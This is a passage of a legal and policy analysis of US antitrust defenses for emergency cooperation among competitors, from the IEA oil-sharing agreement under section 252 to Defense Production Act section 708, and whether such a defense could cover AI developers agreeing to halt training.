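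Companies must also keep records of conversations outside meetings. If the refiner's manager phones a counterpart at Chevron about a draft plan, one of them must record who spoke, when, by what means and what they discussed. They can combine several calls on the same day into one record, and calls about arrangements such as travel need only a brief note. A written message needs no separate record if it has the words "Voluntary Agreement" on its first page and shows that the Department of Energy received a copy. Companies normally deposit their records with the department within 15 days after the end of each month.

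The refiner must also keep full records of its actions under the agreement for five years, including internal documents about meetings. The Department of Energy, the Attorney General and the FTC can ask to see them. Normally, an antitrust investigator would need a legal demand to get such documents from an unwilling company. The Justice Department and the FTC can still use their ordinary investigative powers if a participant refuses.

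A plaintiff may find damaging remarks in this paperwork, but the company has to prove most parts of its defense, and a dated record of who agreed to what is the obvious way to do that.

### Who makes the decisions

The Department of Energy runs the system. It selects companies, receives notice of meetings and keeps the transcripts. But it cannot approve an agreement on its own, which is sensible because it wants the companies' help and so might overlook the harm to competition. The Attorney General makes the antitrust decision and normally gives participants at least 20 days' notice before changing or revoking the agreement. The State Department advises on foreign policy.

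The FTC advises the Attorney General but has no veto. It must publish its views, so an Attorney General who ignores its objections does so publicly. The FTC and the Attorney General must both take part in the drafting from the beginning, and either can propose an alternative that would achieve nearly the same purpose with less harm to competition. Both then monitor what the companies do.

The 1998 amendments show how approval works when everyone agrees. The Department of Energy submitted them on July 7. The FTC replied on July 21 that it had no objection, the Justice Department approved them on July 27, and the Department of Energy published them on August 4, to take effect 20 days later. It took almost seven weeks from submission to the effective date, even though staff from all these agencies had already worked on the text with the oil companies' lawyers. The officials also had a deadline,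 because the Industry Advisory Board was due to meet on September 11 to discuss a test of the stock drawdown procedures.

The FTC pointed out that the amendments had no details on how the companies would deal with each other and with the IEA during a drawdown. Its staff expected to work these out at industry meetings that fall and add them to the agreement later. So the Attorney General approved the new form of cooperation before anyone had settled how it would work. This may not have mattered much for advice and planning, since officials would be at the meetings, but it would have mattered more in an actual drawdown.

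### What changes in an emergency

If the President determines that the treaty requires oil allocation, officials rely less on permission beforehand and more on reports afterward.

| Subject | Ordinary times | Declared allocation emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a meeting to the Department of Energy | 14 days | 14 days if practicable; otherwise a phone call is enough |
| Public notice in the Federal Register | Normally seven days | None |
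| Confidential data | Officials approve each type in writing first | Companies share what the work reasonably requires and tell officials which types they shared |
| A new plan of action | Officials have at least 20 days and must approve it | Officials can shorten the 20 days, and the agreement treats silence as approval |
| Depositing records | Within 15 days after the end of the month | Within seven days after the end of the week |
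| Joint action to allocate oil | Planning and testing only | Allowed, with a report within 72 hours after the end of the week |

The Industry Supply Advisory Group can also stay in continuous session, so its members don't have to announce a new meeting each time they gather.

In their weekly report, the companies must explain how each joint action carries out an approved plan, state who took part and how much oil was involved, and name someone who can answer questions. If the week ends on Saturday, as it does in the rules on depositing records, they can report an action taken on Monday as late as Tuesday of the following week, when a tanker may already have crossed most of an ocean. A plan can set a different reporting schedule, and the Secretary can allow more time.

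The Secretary or the Attorney General can disapprove an action after reading the report, but the company keeps its defense for what it did before it received notice. If officials could withdraw the defense retroactively, a cautious company would wait for clearance before moving any oil, and reporting afterward would save no time. Once a company knows of the objections, it can change what it is doing, so it makes sense for it to bear the risk from then on. If it doesn't correct the problem, the Secretary can make it leave the agreement.

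The protection for earlier actions is limited, because the company must still meet the other conditions of section 252, and a plaintiff would surely point out that the government thought the action fell outside the plan. The company's best response would be to show that the plan's wording supported its interpretation when it acted.

A coordinated stock drawdown does not by itself trigger the faster procedures, because section 252 defines an emergency in terms of allocation. During a drawdown, companies still need prior approval to share confidential data and must give 14 days' notice of meetings or get permission to give less. The 1998 amendments made one exception, allowing the Industry Supply Advisory Group to stay in continuous session during a drawdown as well. But section 6 of the agreement, which authorizes joint action on tankers and refineries, still requires an allocation emergency.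 The Department of Energy's rules are even more out of date. They mention only allocation and the IEA's information system, and they still list telex and telegraph among the ways companies might communicate. One of those rules, *Initiation of meetings*, was still in force in June 2026.

### Agreements to produce less

Section 6 is also the part of the agreement that lets companies change production together, including by drilling or pumping less.

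Letting companies cut production in one place during a shortage can make oil more useful elsewhere. A refinery might make less gasoline to make more heating oil, or run at half capacity so that its crude can go to a refinery closer to the customers who have run out.

The companies may make the change only if the President has declared an allocation emergency, the change is necessary or appropriate for carrying out the IEA's allocation program, and they stay within the agreement and approved plans. The agreement also excludes actions that affect production, refining, transportation or marketing within the United States, unless they are reasonably in accordance with the treaty or an approved plan. But it doesn't limit the size of a cut or require the companies to keep total output steady. The main safeguards are the wording of the plan and the officials who read the reports.

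This clause comes closer than any other part of the agreement to permitting something like an AI training halt, because it lets rival oil companies agree to cut output. But they may do so only to help distribute a scarce product, whereas AI developers would halt training to slow development.

The 1976 agreement allowed the companies to write a detailed plan of action, but GAO told Congress in 1979 that the government still had no plan to clarify when the defense would apply in an emergency. Companies therefore could not be sure that the defense would cover the steps they might have to take. The Attorney General did not add the Second Plan of Action until 1988. If the IEA had triggered allocation in the early 1980s, the companies would have had to either write a plan with the government during the crisis or rely on the general wording of section 6.

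Drafting the Second Plan also exposed a problem with supervision. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1988) describes an early draft by the Departments of Justice and Energy that protected certain Type 1 transactions, the category in which Congress had reserved the power to block the defense. GAO also examined efforts to deal with the blocking abroad of information that American officials needed to review oil transactions with the companies' foreign affiliates. Even if an American company planned an exchange under close supervision, some of the records could end up with a foreign subsidiary, where the antitrust agencies might not be able to see them.

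### How well the system has worked

The IEA has tested its allocation system several times. The test described in GAO's *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement in the International Energy Program* ran in Paris from October 4 to November 18, 1976. It covered the data procedures and the roles of the IEA's staff and the Industry Supply Advisory Group. The fourth test, in 1983, simulated a major disruption and involved all 21 countries then in the IEA. The American participants included the Departments of Energy and State, oil importers, other industrial companies and representatives of ten states.

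GAO's *Assessment of U.S. Participation in the IEA Fourth Test* (1983) found that the test had provided useful training and that a new computer system could help process the data. But GAO's *U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Fourth Emergency Sharing System Test* found that the U.S. agencies had prepared inadequately, coordinated poorly and left important disagreements unresolved. Some of the Department of Energy's assumptions may also have reduced the amount of oil the United States had to share and encouraged companies to offer much more than they would in a real emergency.

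Those generous offers involved imaginary cargoes, so an oil company gave up nothing by making them and gained nothing by arranging for a rival to lose a cargo. The tests could show whether the data arrived on time and the committees understood their jobs, but they were much less useful for finding out whether companies would exploit a shortage when real profits were at stake.

The 1979 shortage after the Iranian revolution was not severe enough to trigger the sharing system, but it gives some evidence of how oil companies behave in a shortage. GAO obtained data from 19 American oil companies. Six large multinationals reported that they had divided their crude among their own domestic and foreign affiliates much as the treaty would have required, and the United States lost some crude as a result. A company generally needs no antitrust defense to move oil within its own corporate group, because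 it has made no agreement with a competitor. Part of the sharing can therefore happen without section 252, but using a rival's tanker or refinery requires an agreement with that rival.

In 1979 GAO reported administrative problems with the antitrust safeguards, the missing plan of action and the secrecy of the monitoring data. In 1981, GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* criticized errors in the data and the lack of a full procedure for settling price disputes. By 1985 the members had agreed on a flexible standard for pricing shared oil, which GAO thought would make companies more willing to take part. But in 1988 GAO still found no timely and effective way to resolve disputes.

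Prices are also a sensitive subject for the antitrust agencies, because companies that are forbidden to collude on prices still have to negotiate the prices of diverted cargoes with each other in an emergency. The IEA's rule was to base the price on comparable commercial transactions, and GAO expected most sellers to ask for the market price. Officials can therefore compare a suspicious price with the market, but this helps less in a panic, when market prices can change by the hour and there may be few comparable sales.

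In November 1979 Congress ordered the Secretary of Energy to report within 120 days on several matters, including how the agencies monitored anticompetitive effects and how much staff and money each assigned to the work. The Attorney General and the FTC had to report separately on how the companies' cooperation affected competition and small businesses, at first at least every six months. Since 1995 they have had to report only at intervals that suit "significant developments and issues", which leaves a lot to their judgment. If they file nothing for years, an outsider can't tell whether they found no problem after a careful look or stopped monitoring the companies.

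The executive branch seems to have done little to evaluate the arrangement as a whole. In 1978, GAO recommended that the Departments of State and Energy evaluate the IEA in a report to Congress. When GAO asked again in 1993, officials from those departments, the Treasury and the White House knew of no evaluation of American participation that any of them had carried out. GAO had generally concluded that participation benefited the United States, but that conclusion does not show whether the antitrust safeguards worked.

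In 1979, 1981 and 1983, GAO described weaknesses in planning, data and pricing, but not collusion. This is only mildly reassuring, because GAO was reviewing how well a test went rather than looking for a cartel. The Department of Energy also reported no abuse in its 1998 account of the system, but it was explaining why the companies needed more protection and had no particular reason to discuss abuse.

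It is also unclear whether any company has ever pleaded the defense in court. The 1998 account mentions no such case, and there had been little to sue over, since the IEA had never triggered allocation and a simulated shipment does not deprive a customer of oil. If no court has ruled on the defense, companies have only the statute's wording to go on when judging how broad "reasonable contemplation" is and whether they could lose their protection over one missing record.

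## The 1990-91 Gulf crisis: a defense that did not cover the measure used

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 set off the first major oil crisis after the companies got their Second Plan of Action. That plan described how they could help the IEA allocate oil, but in this crisis IEA members released oil from their stocks instead. Section 252 did not protect the companies for helping with that.

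### A price shock without an allocation emergency

The IEA had been able to coordinate stock releases since a 1984 decision. According to the Department of Energy, the Governing Board had concluded that in most disruptions a prompt release could restore supply quickly and limit the economic damage. But section 252, in the version of the U.S. Code then in force, applied only to agreements that carried out the treaty's provisions on allocation and the information system.

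Congress amended section 252 in July 1985 but did not extend the antitrust defense to drawdown. In February 1988, GAO reported on efforts by the Justice Department and the FTC to expand the companies' protection, but those efforts still concerned the oil-sharing system.

Oil sharing did not suit the crisis of 1990. About a week after the invasion, the IEA's Governing Board found that there was "no physical shortage of oil" and no need to activate the sharing system, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ Newsletter* (1990). The board reminded companies of the 1979 crisis and advised them to "avoid abnormal spot purchases", meaning unusual buying of single cargoes at the day's price. By October the embargo on Iraq and Kuwait had taken 4.3 million barrels a day off the market. The IEA thought it could manage if the losses did not grow, and was relying partly on companies to draw down their own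 stocks, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA Expects Precarious Near Term World Oil Supply/Demand Balance* (1990).

Prices still rose sharply. A country that can replace its lost cargoes only at a much higher price suffers economic harm, even though its loss of supplies is far below the 7 percent that would start allocation.

The IEA responded with a contingency plan for its members to put 2.5 million barrels a day on the market, well over half of what the embargo had removed. In January 1991 the United States contributed 17 million barrels from its Strategic Petroleum Reserve, about as much as the whole plan would supply in a week.

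According to the Department of Energy, section 252's limits prevented the IEA from asking American companies for their views on preparing this plan. Those views could have been useful, because crude sold from government storage has to be shipped to a refinery that can process that grade, and the companies knew which refineries had room.

Section 252 had always covered planning and testing the allocation system in ordinary times, so the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Energy Policy and Conservation Act Amendments* (1997) overstates the gap when it says that companies had protection for sharing information at the IEA only once losses reached the 7 percent trigger. The problem in 1990 was that the defense covered meetings to plan an allocation that nobody expected to carry out, but not meetings to plan the stock release that governments were about to make.

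A single company could probably have given the IEA its opinion in private without much risk, since it would not have been agreeing on anything with a competitor. But the IEA usually got its advice from groups of companies, in which rivals would have discussed how much oil was about to reach the market, where and when. A court applying the rule of reason might have found those discussions lawful, but few company lawyers would have wanted to risk treble damages on that during a price spike.

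The gap did not stop the release, which the Senate committee later called a successful test of coordinated drawdown. Oil & Gas Journal's *What IEA Has Told the Oil Market* (1991) complained that in late 1990 the agency had seemed likely only to hold meetings and deny that there was a physical shortage, but praised it for showing that it would release oil in some circumstances. It's hard to know whether company advice would have improved the plan.

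### Changing the statute

Congress took more than seven years to close the gap. In 1992 it allowed sales from the reserve in response to severe price increases but did not extend the companies' defense. In 1995 it amended section 252 again without adding drawdown.

The executive branch eventually proposed extending the defense, and the Senate committee endorsed the idea in June 1997. The change was a small part of a bill that also dealt with insulating poor families' homes and with Hawaii's right to buy oil from the reserve. The House and Senate sent amendments back and forth until May 19, 1998, and the bill became law on June 1 as U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-177* (1998). (The Department of Energy's notice that August twice misprints the number as 105-77.)

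By then the wider authority for American participation in the IEA had expired, on September 30, 1997. The new law changed the expiration year to 1999. Unless another law applied, the companies may have had no defense during the eight months in between, even for allocation planning.

The main amendment replaced the words "allocation and information provisions" with "international emergency response provisions". The new term still covers allocation and its information system. It also covers measures the Governing Board has adopted for the coordinated drawdown of stocks that governments hold or control, and for complementary actions governments take during an actual or impending disruption. The 1984 decision appears in the statute only as an example, so the defense can cover a new board decision on drawdown without another amendment by Congress.

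Some smaller changes also helped the companies. They can now show that an action was within the reasonable contemplation of the voluntary agreement itself. The old text mentioned only a plan of action, and the Second Plan of Action dealt only with allocation. A declared emergency is still required, but only for allocating oil. Congress kept the rule that companies working with the IEA cannot use section 708 instead.

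### The approval letters

Companies could not rely on the new protection until the Attorney General had amended the voluntary agreement. The Justice Department approved the amendments in July 1998, satisfied that the safeguards against price collusion were good enough for the companies to start helping the IEA develop a drawdown plan.

In the letters the agencies exchanged, the Justice Department and the FTC described the new protection in terms of companies advising the IEA on drawdown, while the Department of Energy wrote that it covered both planning a drawdown and implementing it. The amended agreement lets companies consult and exchange data to "develop, test or implement" the IEA's measures. But joint operations still require an allocation emergency, so the antitrust agencies' description is closer to what companies can do in practice.

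The Justice Department also promised to help draft further amendments "as needed", which could have supplied the details of company cooperation that the FTC had found missing. It is unclear whether anyone wrote them. If a plaintiff challenged a conversation held during a drawdown, a company with a detailed plan could point to the relevant clause. Without such a plan, it would have to argue that the conversation was within the reasonable contemplation of an agreement that says little about drawdown.

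### Stock releases since 1998

IEA members have taken five more collective actions since the amendment, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*:

- in 2005, after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita damaged oil rigs, pipelines and refineries in the Gulf of Mexico;
- in 2011, during the Libyan civil war;
- twice in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine;
- in March 2026, after war in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

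All five were stock releases. According to Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026), the two in 2022 totaled 183 million barrels, less than half of what members pledged in 2026.

Companies can now advise the IEA before a release. IEA staff can consult the Industry Advisory Board while they assess how much oil the market has lost and how much stock and spare production is available. Board members also take part in the IEA's emergency exercises. In 2018 the Department of Energy gave notice under section 252 that they would attend one in Paris that June. But the IEA's list of its collective actions does not describe what companies advised in 2005, 2011 or 2022, and it is unclear whether their advice affected any of those releases.

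In 2026 there was little time for advice. The war began on February 28 and soon cut oil exports through the strait to less than a tenth of their earlier level, according to the IEA (2026). Governments met on March 10 and agreed on the release the next day. A company meeting usually requires 14 days' notice, longer than the 11 days between the start of the war and the decision, although the Department of Energy can accept shorter notice. The March meetings in the notice that PolicyRisk summarized took place two weeks after the decision. Company experts may have advised the IEA earlier, but the published notices don't show whether they did.

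For the June meetings, the Department of Energy listed the collective action under a session open only to member countries. It listed the American industry's response to the crisis under a separate joint session of the emergency and oil market committees, which company representatives could attend. This suggests that the companies mainly reported on the crisis rather than helping governments decide how much oil to release, although they could have given advice at other meetings.

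The 2026 release is still under way. Crellin and Landauro reported in *IEA says total oil stock release will exceed 400 million barrels* (2026) that the oil still to come in October included more than 20 million barrels of diesel. European countries plan to finish their part by January 2027, according to AFP's *European nations to release 42.6m barrels of oil*. Euronews' *G7's 100-million-barrel pledge tied to March oil release* (2026) reports that the October pledge by the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, was part of the March action, not a new one.

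### Whose oil the defense covers

The amended defense covers the drawdown of stocks that governments "held or controlled". That fits the United States, which keeps its emergency oil in a government reserve. Many other members instead require companies to store a minimum amount. In a crisis, these governments lower the minimum, and the companies may sell the difference.

These obligated industry stocks made up 119 million of the 426 million barrels in the IEA's breakdown of the 2026 release (IEA, 2026). Another 280 million were public stocks and 28 million were extra production. The whole American share of 172.2 million barrels was public crude. Britain, Italy and Spain relied entirely on obligated stocks. By mid-March, governments across Europe had committed 74.8 million barrels of industry stocks and 32.7 million of their own (IEA, 2026).

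An American company with a refinery in Britain might therefore ask whether section 252 covers its discussions with rivals about the British release. It could argue that the government controls the oil, because the company cannot sell it without permission. A plaintiff could answer that this control ends once the government lowers the requirement, and the company then decides for itself when to sell. The company's argument is stronger for advice on how far governments should lower the requirement, but weak for an agreement among companies about when to sell the oil, because that would be an ordinary sales decision.

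The defense does not extend to stocks that companies hold purely for their own business. In August 1990, the IEA advised companies to avoid unusual spot purchases and use their own oil. Each company could decide on its own to do this. But if several had met and agreed to stay out of the spot market, they would have been agreeing to hold down a price, which is illegal per se under *Socony-Vacuum*. The 1998 amendment would not have helped them had it been in force, because they would not have been drawing down government stocks.

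The defense also depends on the IEA. About ten days before the 2026 war, Energy Secretary Chris Wright threatened to take the United States out of the agency (Storrow, 2026, *Trump officials scorned IEA. Now it's helping them navigate an oil crisis*). If he had done so, the statute would still have referred to measures of the IEA's Governing Board, but American officials would no longer have had a seat on the board. American companies might not have been able to make much use of the defense.

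### Would a broader defense have been better?

The Gulf crisis is good evidence that a narrow defense can go out of date. Congress wrote the defense in 1975 for allocation. The IEA adopted stock drawdown in 1984 and used it in 1991, but the companies had no protection for helping with it until 1998. The Attorney General could not fix this by approving a new plan, because the limit was in the statute. All six of the IEA's collective actions have been stock releases.

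There is still a serious argument for keeping the defense narrow. Governments can release their own oil without any agreement among companies, so a broad right to cooperate would have added little to the supply in 1991, and it might have given companies an excuse for unnecessary discussions. For example, refiners bid against each other for oil from the American reserve. If they met beforehand to advise on the sale, they could also agree on who would bid for which cargo. A defense for any action that helps in an oil crisis would make such an agreement harder to challenge, at a time when high prices make collusion especially profitable.

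But it is hard to show that the narrow wording prevented any abuse. Companies never used the defense for a real allocation before 1998, so the lack of known collusion is weak evidence of what they would have done with more freedom. The narrow wording can also reduce supervision. A federal employee has to attend any meeting that section 252 covers, and someone has to keep a record. At meetings it does not cover, rivals who discuss the crisis face only the ordinary threat of a lawsuit, which will deter cautious companies but may not deter others.

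The case for a narrow defense is much stronger for joint action than for advice. When companies pool tankers or jointly change what their refineries make, they replace competition with a common decision, and Congress had good reason to specify when they may do so. When they tell the IEA that a port is full or that a grade of crude is hard to refine, governments still make the decision. Advice can still harm competition, since a company that learns how much oil its rivals hold can use this in setting its own prices. But officials can limit this risk by combining the companies' figures and watching the meeting, whichever measure the IEA is considering.

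Congress could therefore have protected supervised advice on any emergency measure the IEA was considering, but protected joint action only under an approved plan and in a declared emergency. That would have let the IEA consult American companies in 1990 without letting the companies divide up the bids for the government's oil.

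## The Defense Production Act: a general defense for approved cooperation

Congress wrote section 252 for one industry and one international agency. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which the oil companies used in the Suez crisis and briefly for the IEA, is much broader. A President can use it to let competitors in any industry work together for national defense, except in cooperation with the IEA, which now has its own statute. Since 2020 the federal government has used section 708 for medical supplies, nuclear fuel and munitions. If any existing law could protect AI developers who agreed to halt training, it would probably be this one.

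### How an agreement gets approved

Only the President can start the process. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, he must find that current conditions "may pose a direct threat" to national defense or to the programs that prepare for it. This test is not hard to meet, since a possible threat is enough. He can then delegate the work to a sponsoring official whose post requires Senate confirmation, such as a cabinet secretary.

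Companies can lobby for an agreement, but the defense covers them only if the President initiated the agreement. If rivals work out the terms among themselves and then take them to the government, the defense probably doesn't cover those earlier talks.

The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before talking to companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to hold the talks. The antitrust authorities can therefore stop a proposal before competitors have met. If an event has damaged critical infrastructure and the President personally decides that an agreement is necessary, the sponsor can skip the ten-day consultation but still needs the Attorney General's approval.

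The sponsor also needs published rules on how companies will develop and carry out agreements, and new rules cannot take effect for at least 30 days. Under those rules, the sponsor or a delegate chairs every drafting meeting, and the Attorney General and the FTC chair must attend or send someone. The public gets seven days' notice. Anyone interested can attend, unless the sponsor finds that the discussion will involve matters such as classified information or trade secrets. Each meeting must have a verbatim transcript, and the public can read the parts that are not secret.

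The agreement then needs two written decisions to take effect. The sponsor must certify that the agreement is necessary and send a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, must find that the same purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" by an agreement that harms competition less, or with no agreement at all. Each plan of action under the agreement needs the same two decisions. Unlike Type 1 activities under section 252, these agreements have no waiting period in which Congress can block them.

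While companies carry out the agreement, a federal employee must attend their meetings, and the Attorney General and the FTC must monitor the companies. The participants have to be reasonably representative of their industry, which makes it harder for a few large companies to get approval for an agreement that excludes everyone else. The agreement expires after five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General repeat their decisions. Either can end it sooner, and the companies lose protection for anything they do afterward.

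Section 708 is one of four sections of the Defense Production Act that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Most of the act does expire, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times. Congress last amended section 708 in 2022, and only to update references to another law, according to the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*.

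Section 708 does not define "national defense", and the part of the Act that does can expire. During a lapse, the President could presumably still approve an agreement, but a plaintiff could dispute what the term meant. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. It was next due to expire on September 30, 2026, but the Trump administration was planning to use the Act to increase fuel production that October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, so the rest of the Act was apparently still in force.

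### What each side must prove

The defense applies to civil and criminal cases under the federal antitrust laws and similar state laws. A company that relies on it must prove that:

- it acted while developing an agreement that the President had initiated, or a plan of action under one, or in order to carry out an approved agreement or plan;
- it complied with section 708 and the sponsor's rules, and followed the terms of the agreement or plan;
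- its action was specified in the agreement or plan or was within its scope, unless the company was still helping to draft it;
- the President or the sponsor authorized the agreement and "actively supervised" it.

Most of this resembles section 252, but that section doesn't require active supervision. A company keeps its defense under the oil agreement even if an official fails to act, whereas a company that followed every rule under section 708 could still lose its defense because the sponsor's staff had stopped checking. When a state authorizes companies to restrict competition, courts already require active supervision, which means officials must actually review what the companies do, not just have the power to. A court would probably read section 708 the same way.

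The company's opponent can defeat the defense by proving that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". Until 1991, section 708 instead had a good-faith test like the one in section 708A that several agencies had criticized.

The Act's current wording could help AI developers. Section 252 denies the defense for actions taken for the purpose of injuring competition, and a plaintiff could argue that developers who halt training together to stop racing each other have that purpose. Under the Act, the plaintiff would instead have to prove that they meant to break the law, which would be harder if the Attorney General had approved their agreement in writing.

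Section 708 also gives a company a defense against a breach-of-contract claim if the main cause of the breach was action it took "during an emergency" to carry out an approved agreement. A developer that had promised a customer a new model might need this defense. But section 708 does not define "emergency", and the developer would still have to do what it could to limit the customer's losses.

### Medical supplies in the pandemic

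On March 27, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump delegated his section 708 authority to the Secretaries of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, already had rules for voluntary agreements dating from 1981, so it did not have to write new ones. Even so, its pandemic agreement did not take effect until August, almost five months after the delegation.

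FEMA worked with manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies to coordinate information sharing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This can help in a shortage because a distributor may not otherwise know that a rival is already sending masks to the same hospital. The antitrust risk is the same as when oil companies share data about their stocks.

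Some members of Congress later worried that FEMA was not equipped to use the Act independently or to coordinate other agencies' use of it. FEMA acknowledged that it might not have had enough trained staff, which may have added to the confusion among agencies. These criticisms concern FEMA's use of the whole Act, including its contracts for scarce supplies, so they do not show that the companies abused the agreement or that it failed. But a shortage of trained officials is a legal risk for the companies, because their defense under section 708 depends on active supervision.

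The Act's definition of national defense includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, the protection of critical infrastructure, and some kinds of emergency preparedness. It does not explicitly include public health emergencies, though a House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would add them. FEMA used section 708 for the pandemic in 2020 without such a change, and a President might also use it for AI before Congress changes the definition.

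### Nuclear fuel and munitions

The United States imports nearly all the uranium concentrate its nuclear reactors use and depends heavily on foreign companies to enrich uranium. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Secretary of Energy to seek voluntary agreements with American nuclear companies that would let them buy enriched uranium together. The order gave priority to companies that had met objective milestones. Joint buying by competitors can be efficient, but they can also use it to hold down the price they pay.

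The Department of Energy set out the necessary rules on August 25, 2025, in *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025). It considered the matter too urgent to take comments beforehand, as is usual, so it took them during the 30 days before the rules came into force. The Justice Department published its approval of the first agreement on December 19, according to PolicyRisk's *Defense Act Trumps Antitrust in Energy Deal Approval* (2025), almost four months after the rules and nearly seven months after the President's order.

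On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department approved a revised voluntary agreement and related plans of action for the Energy Department's Defense Production Act consortium. The Justice Department describes the members only as domestic nuclear energy companies. They may work together to ensure enough capacity at every stage of the fuel supply chain, from mining and enrichment to fabrication and recycling, according to the department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary Agreement*. Ted Garrish, the assistant secretary for nuclear energy, said then that he looked forward to "rapid progress on near term goals", which suggests that most of the work was still ahead.

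The Energy Department needed little to establish that there was a threat. It reasoned that the President had "effectively made such a finding" when he signed an order describing the country's energy problems. One problem it cited from the order was "the global race to dominate in artificial intelligence", which will require a lot of electricity. The administration has therefore already used section 708 to help AI developers, though to speed them up rather than to let them halt.

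In June 2026, President Trump signed a memo calling for voluntary agreements to remove production bottlenecks in the munitions industry. Michael Cadenazzi, an assistant secretary of defense, said the agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (2026). Because 10 to 12 companies now wanted to make solid rocket motors, he wanted to bring all the suppliers together to discuss how best to approach the market. A conversation about which company should invest in what could easily become an agreement to divide the market, which could expose the companies to antitrust liability if they had no defense.

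### Could the President use it for a training halt?

If a court treated a coordinated pause in AI development as an output restriction, it would find the pause illegal per se, as Lawfare points out. Even then, Section 708 could protect developers without new legislation.

The idea of using the Act for agreements among AI developers is not new, but the debate in 2026 has centered on a new exemption. Senators tried to add it to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than that debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection.

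Other parts of the Defense Production Act have come up in AI policy. President Biden used the Act in a since-rescinded order to make developers report on their training and safety tests. Republicans and the industry regarded this as overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to get access to the AI developer Anthropic's technology without the company's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The House renewal bill would create a subcommittee to study how AI and other technologies affect national defense.

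Section 708 does not let the government compel anyone, so a developer that refused to join a halt could keep training.

#### The case for

Suppose tests suggest that the next generation of AI models could disable power grids, and the President wants the leading developers to stop training for six months while utilities improve their defenses. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity". Courts usually defer to a President's judgment about threats to national security. The President could also make a much more explicit finding than the one behind the nuclear consortium.

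Section 708 used to describe the purpose of voluntary agreements as defense through preparedness programs and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". In 2009 Congress replaced this with a plain reference to national defense. This change weakens the argument that section 708 covers only agreements to produce more, because a court would have to restore language that Congress removed.

The procedures also already exist. The Energy Department's rules cover only nuclear companies, but the Departments of Commerce and Defense, among others, concurred in FEMA's rules in 1981. One of them might therefore be able to sponsor an AI agreement without writing its own rules.

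#### The case against

The Act as a whole is still mainly about ensuring the country can produce what it needs. The section's heading refers to expanding production, and the nuclear and munitions agreements are meant to increase supply. Approving an agreement to stop making something would be a very different use of the Act. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of major economic and political importance. A plaintiff would argue that halting the most advanced AI development is such a decision. The government could answer that it was not forcing anyone to stop. That would make the precedent less relevant but might not satisfy a skeptical court.

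The Attorney General's finding would also be difficult to make. If the danger is that criminals will use a new model to attack the grid, developers could agree to restrict access to it, which harms competition less than an agreement not to train it. The Attorney General would have to explain why restricting access was not enough. Two possible reasons are that thieves could steal the finished model and that the model could do serious damage while its developer was testing it before release.

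Speed is also a problem. Just Security notes that the usual ways of getting advice from the antitrust agencies often take months, which is too slow for urgent work on AI. The formal waiting periods in section 708 are short, but FEMA needed almost five months to complete the process and the Energy Department needed nearly seven. Officials could reduce the delay by negotiating a standby agreement before an emergency, as they did for oil allocation.

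The executive branch is currently unlikely to cooperate. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down, and it identifies President Trump's opposition as one of the main obstacles. The administration has dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as an attempt to protect themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies asking for both regulation and antitrust exemptions were sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Attorney General would have to consult Ferguson about an agreement, but he could not veto it.

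Even with a willing President, the protection might not last. A successor's Attorney General could end the agreement at any time, and a developer that kept refusing to train under its deal with competitors would have no defense from then on.

An approved halt would almost certainly lead to lawsuits. One suit already accuses four AI developers of illegally agreeing to slow development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In a suit over an approved halt, the developers would have to prove that the government had approved it in accordance with section 708, so the plaintiff could challenge the President's authority as well as the developers' conduct.

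If the court decided that section 708 could not cover a halt, the developers could owe treble damages for the whole period, even though they had done what the government approved. Section 707 of the Act would be little help. It protects people who comply with an order that a court later finds invalid, but a voluntary agreement is not obviously an order, and section 708 rules out any antitrust defense under the Act except its own.

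The legal risk would depend heavily on what the developers agreed to. If they only shared test results or warned each other about stolen models, the agreement would resemble FEMA's information sharing and would not limit output. A six-month halt tied to a specific danger to the power grid would be a harder case, but the government would have a serious argument from the Act's text. An open-ended halt, lasting until researchers could show that more capable models were safe, would be the riskiest because the threat would be harder to describe as direct, officials would have to supervise the developers for years, and the government would have to justify the agreement again every five years.

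## How antitrust law would treat an agreement to halt AI training

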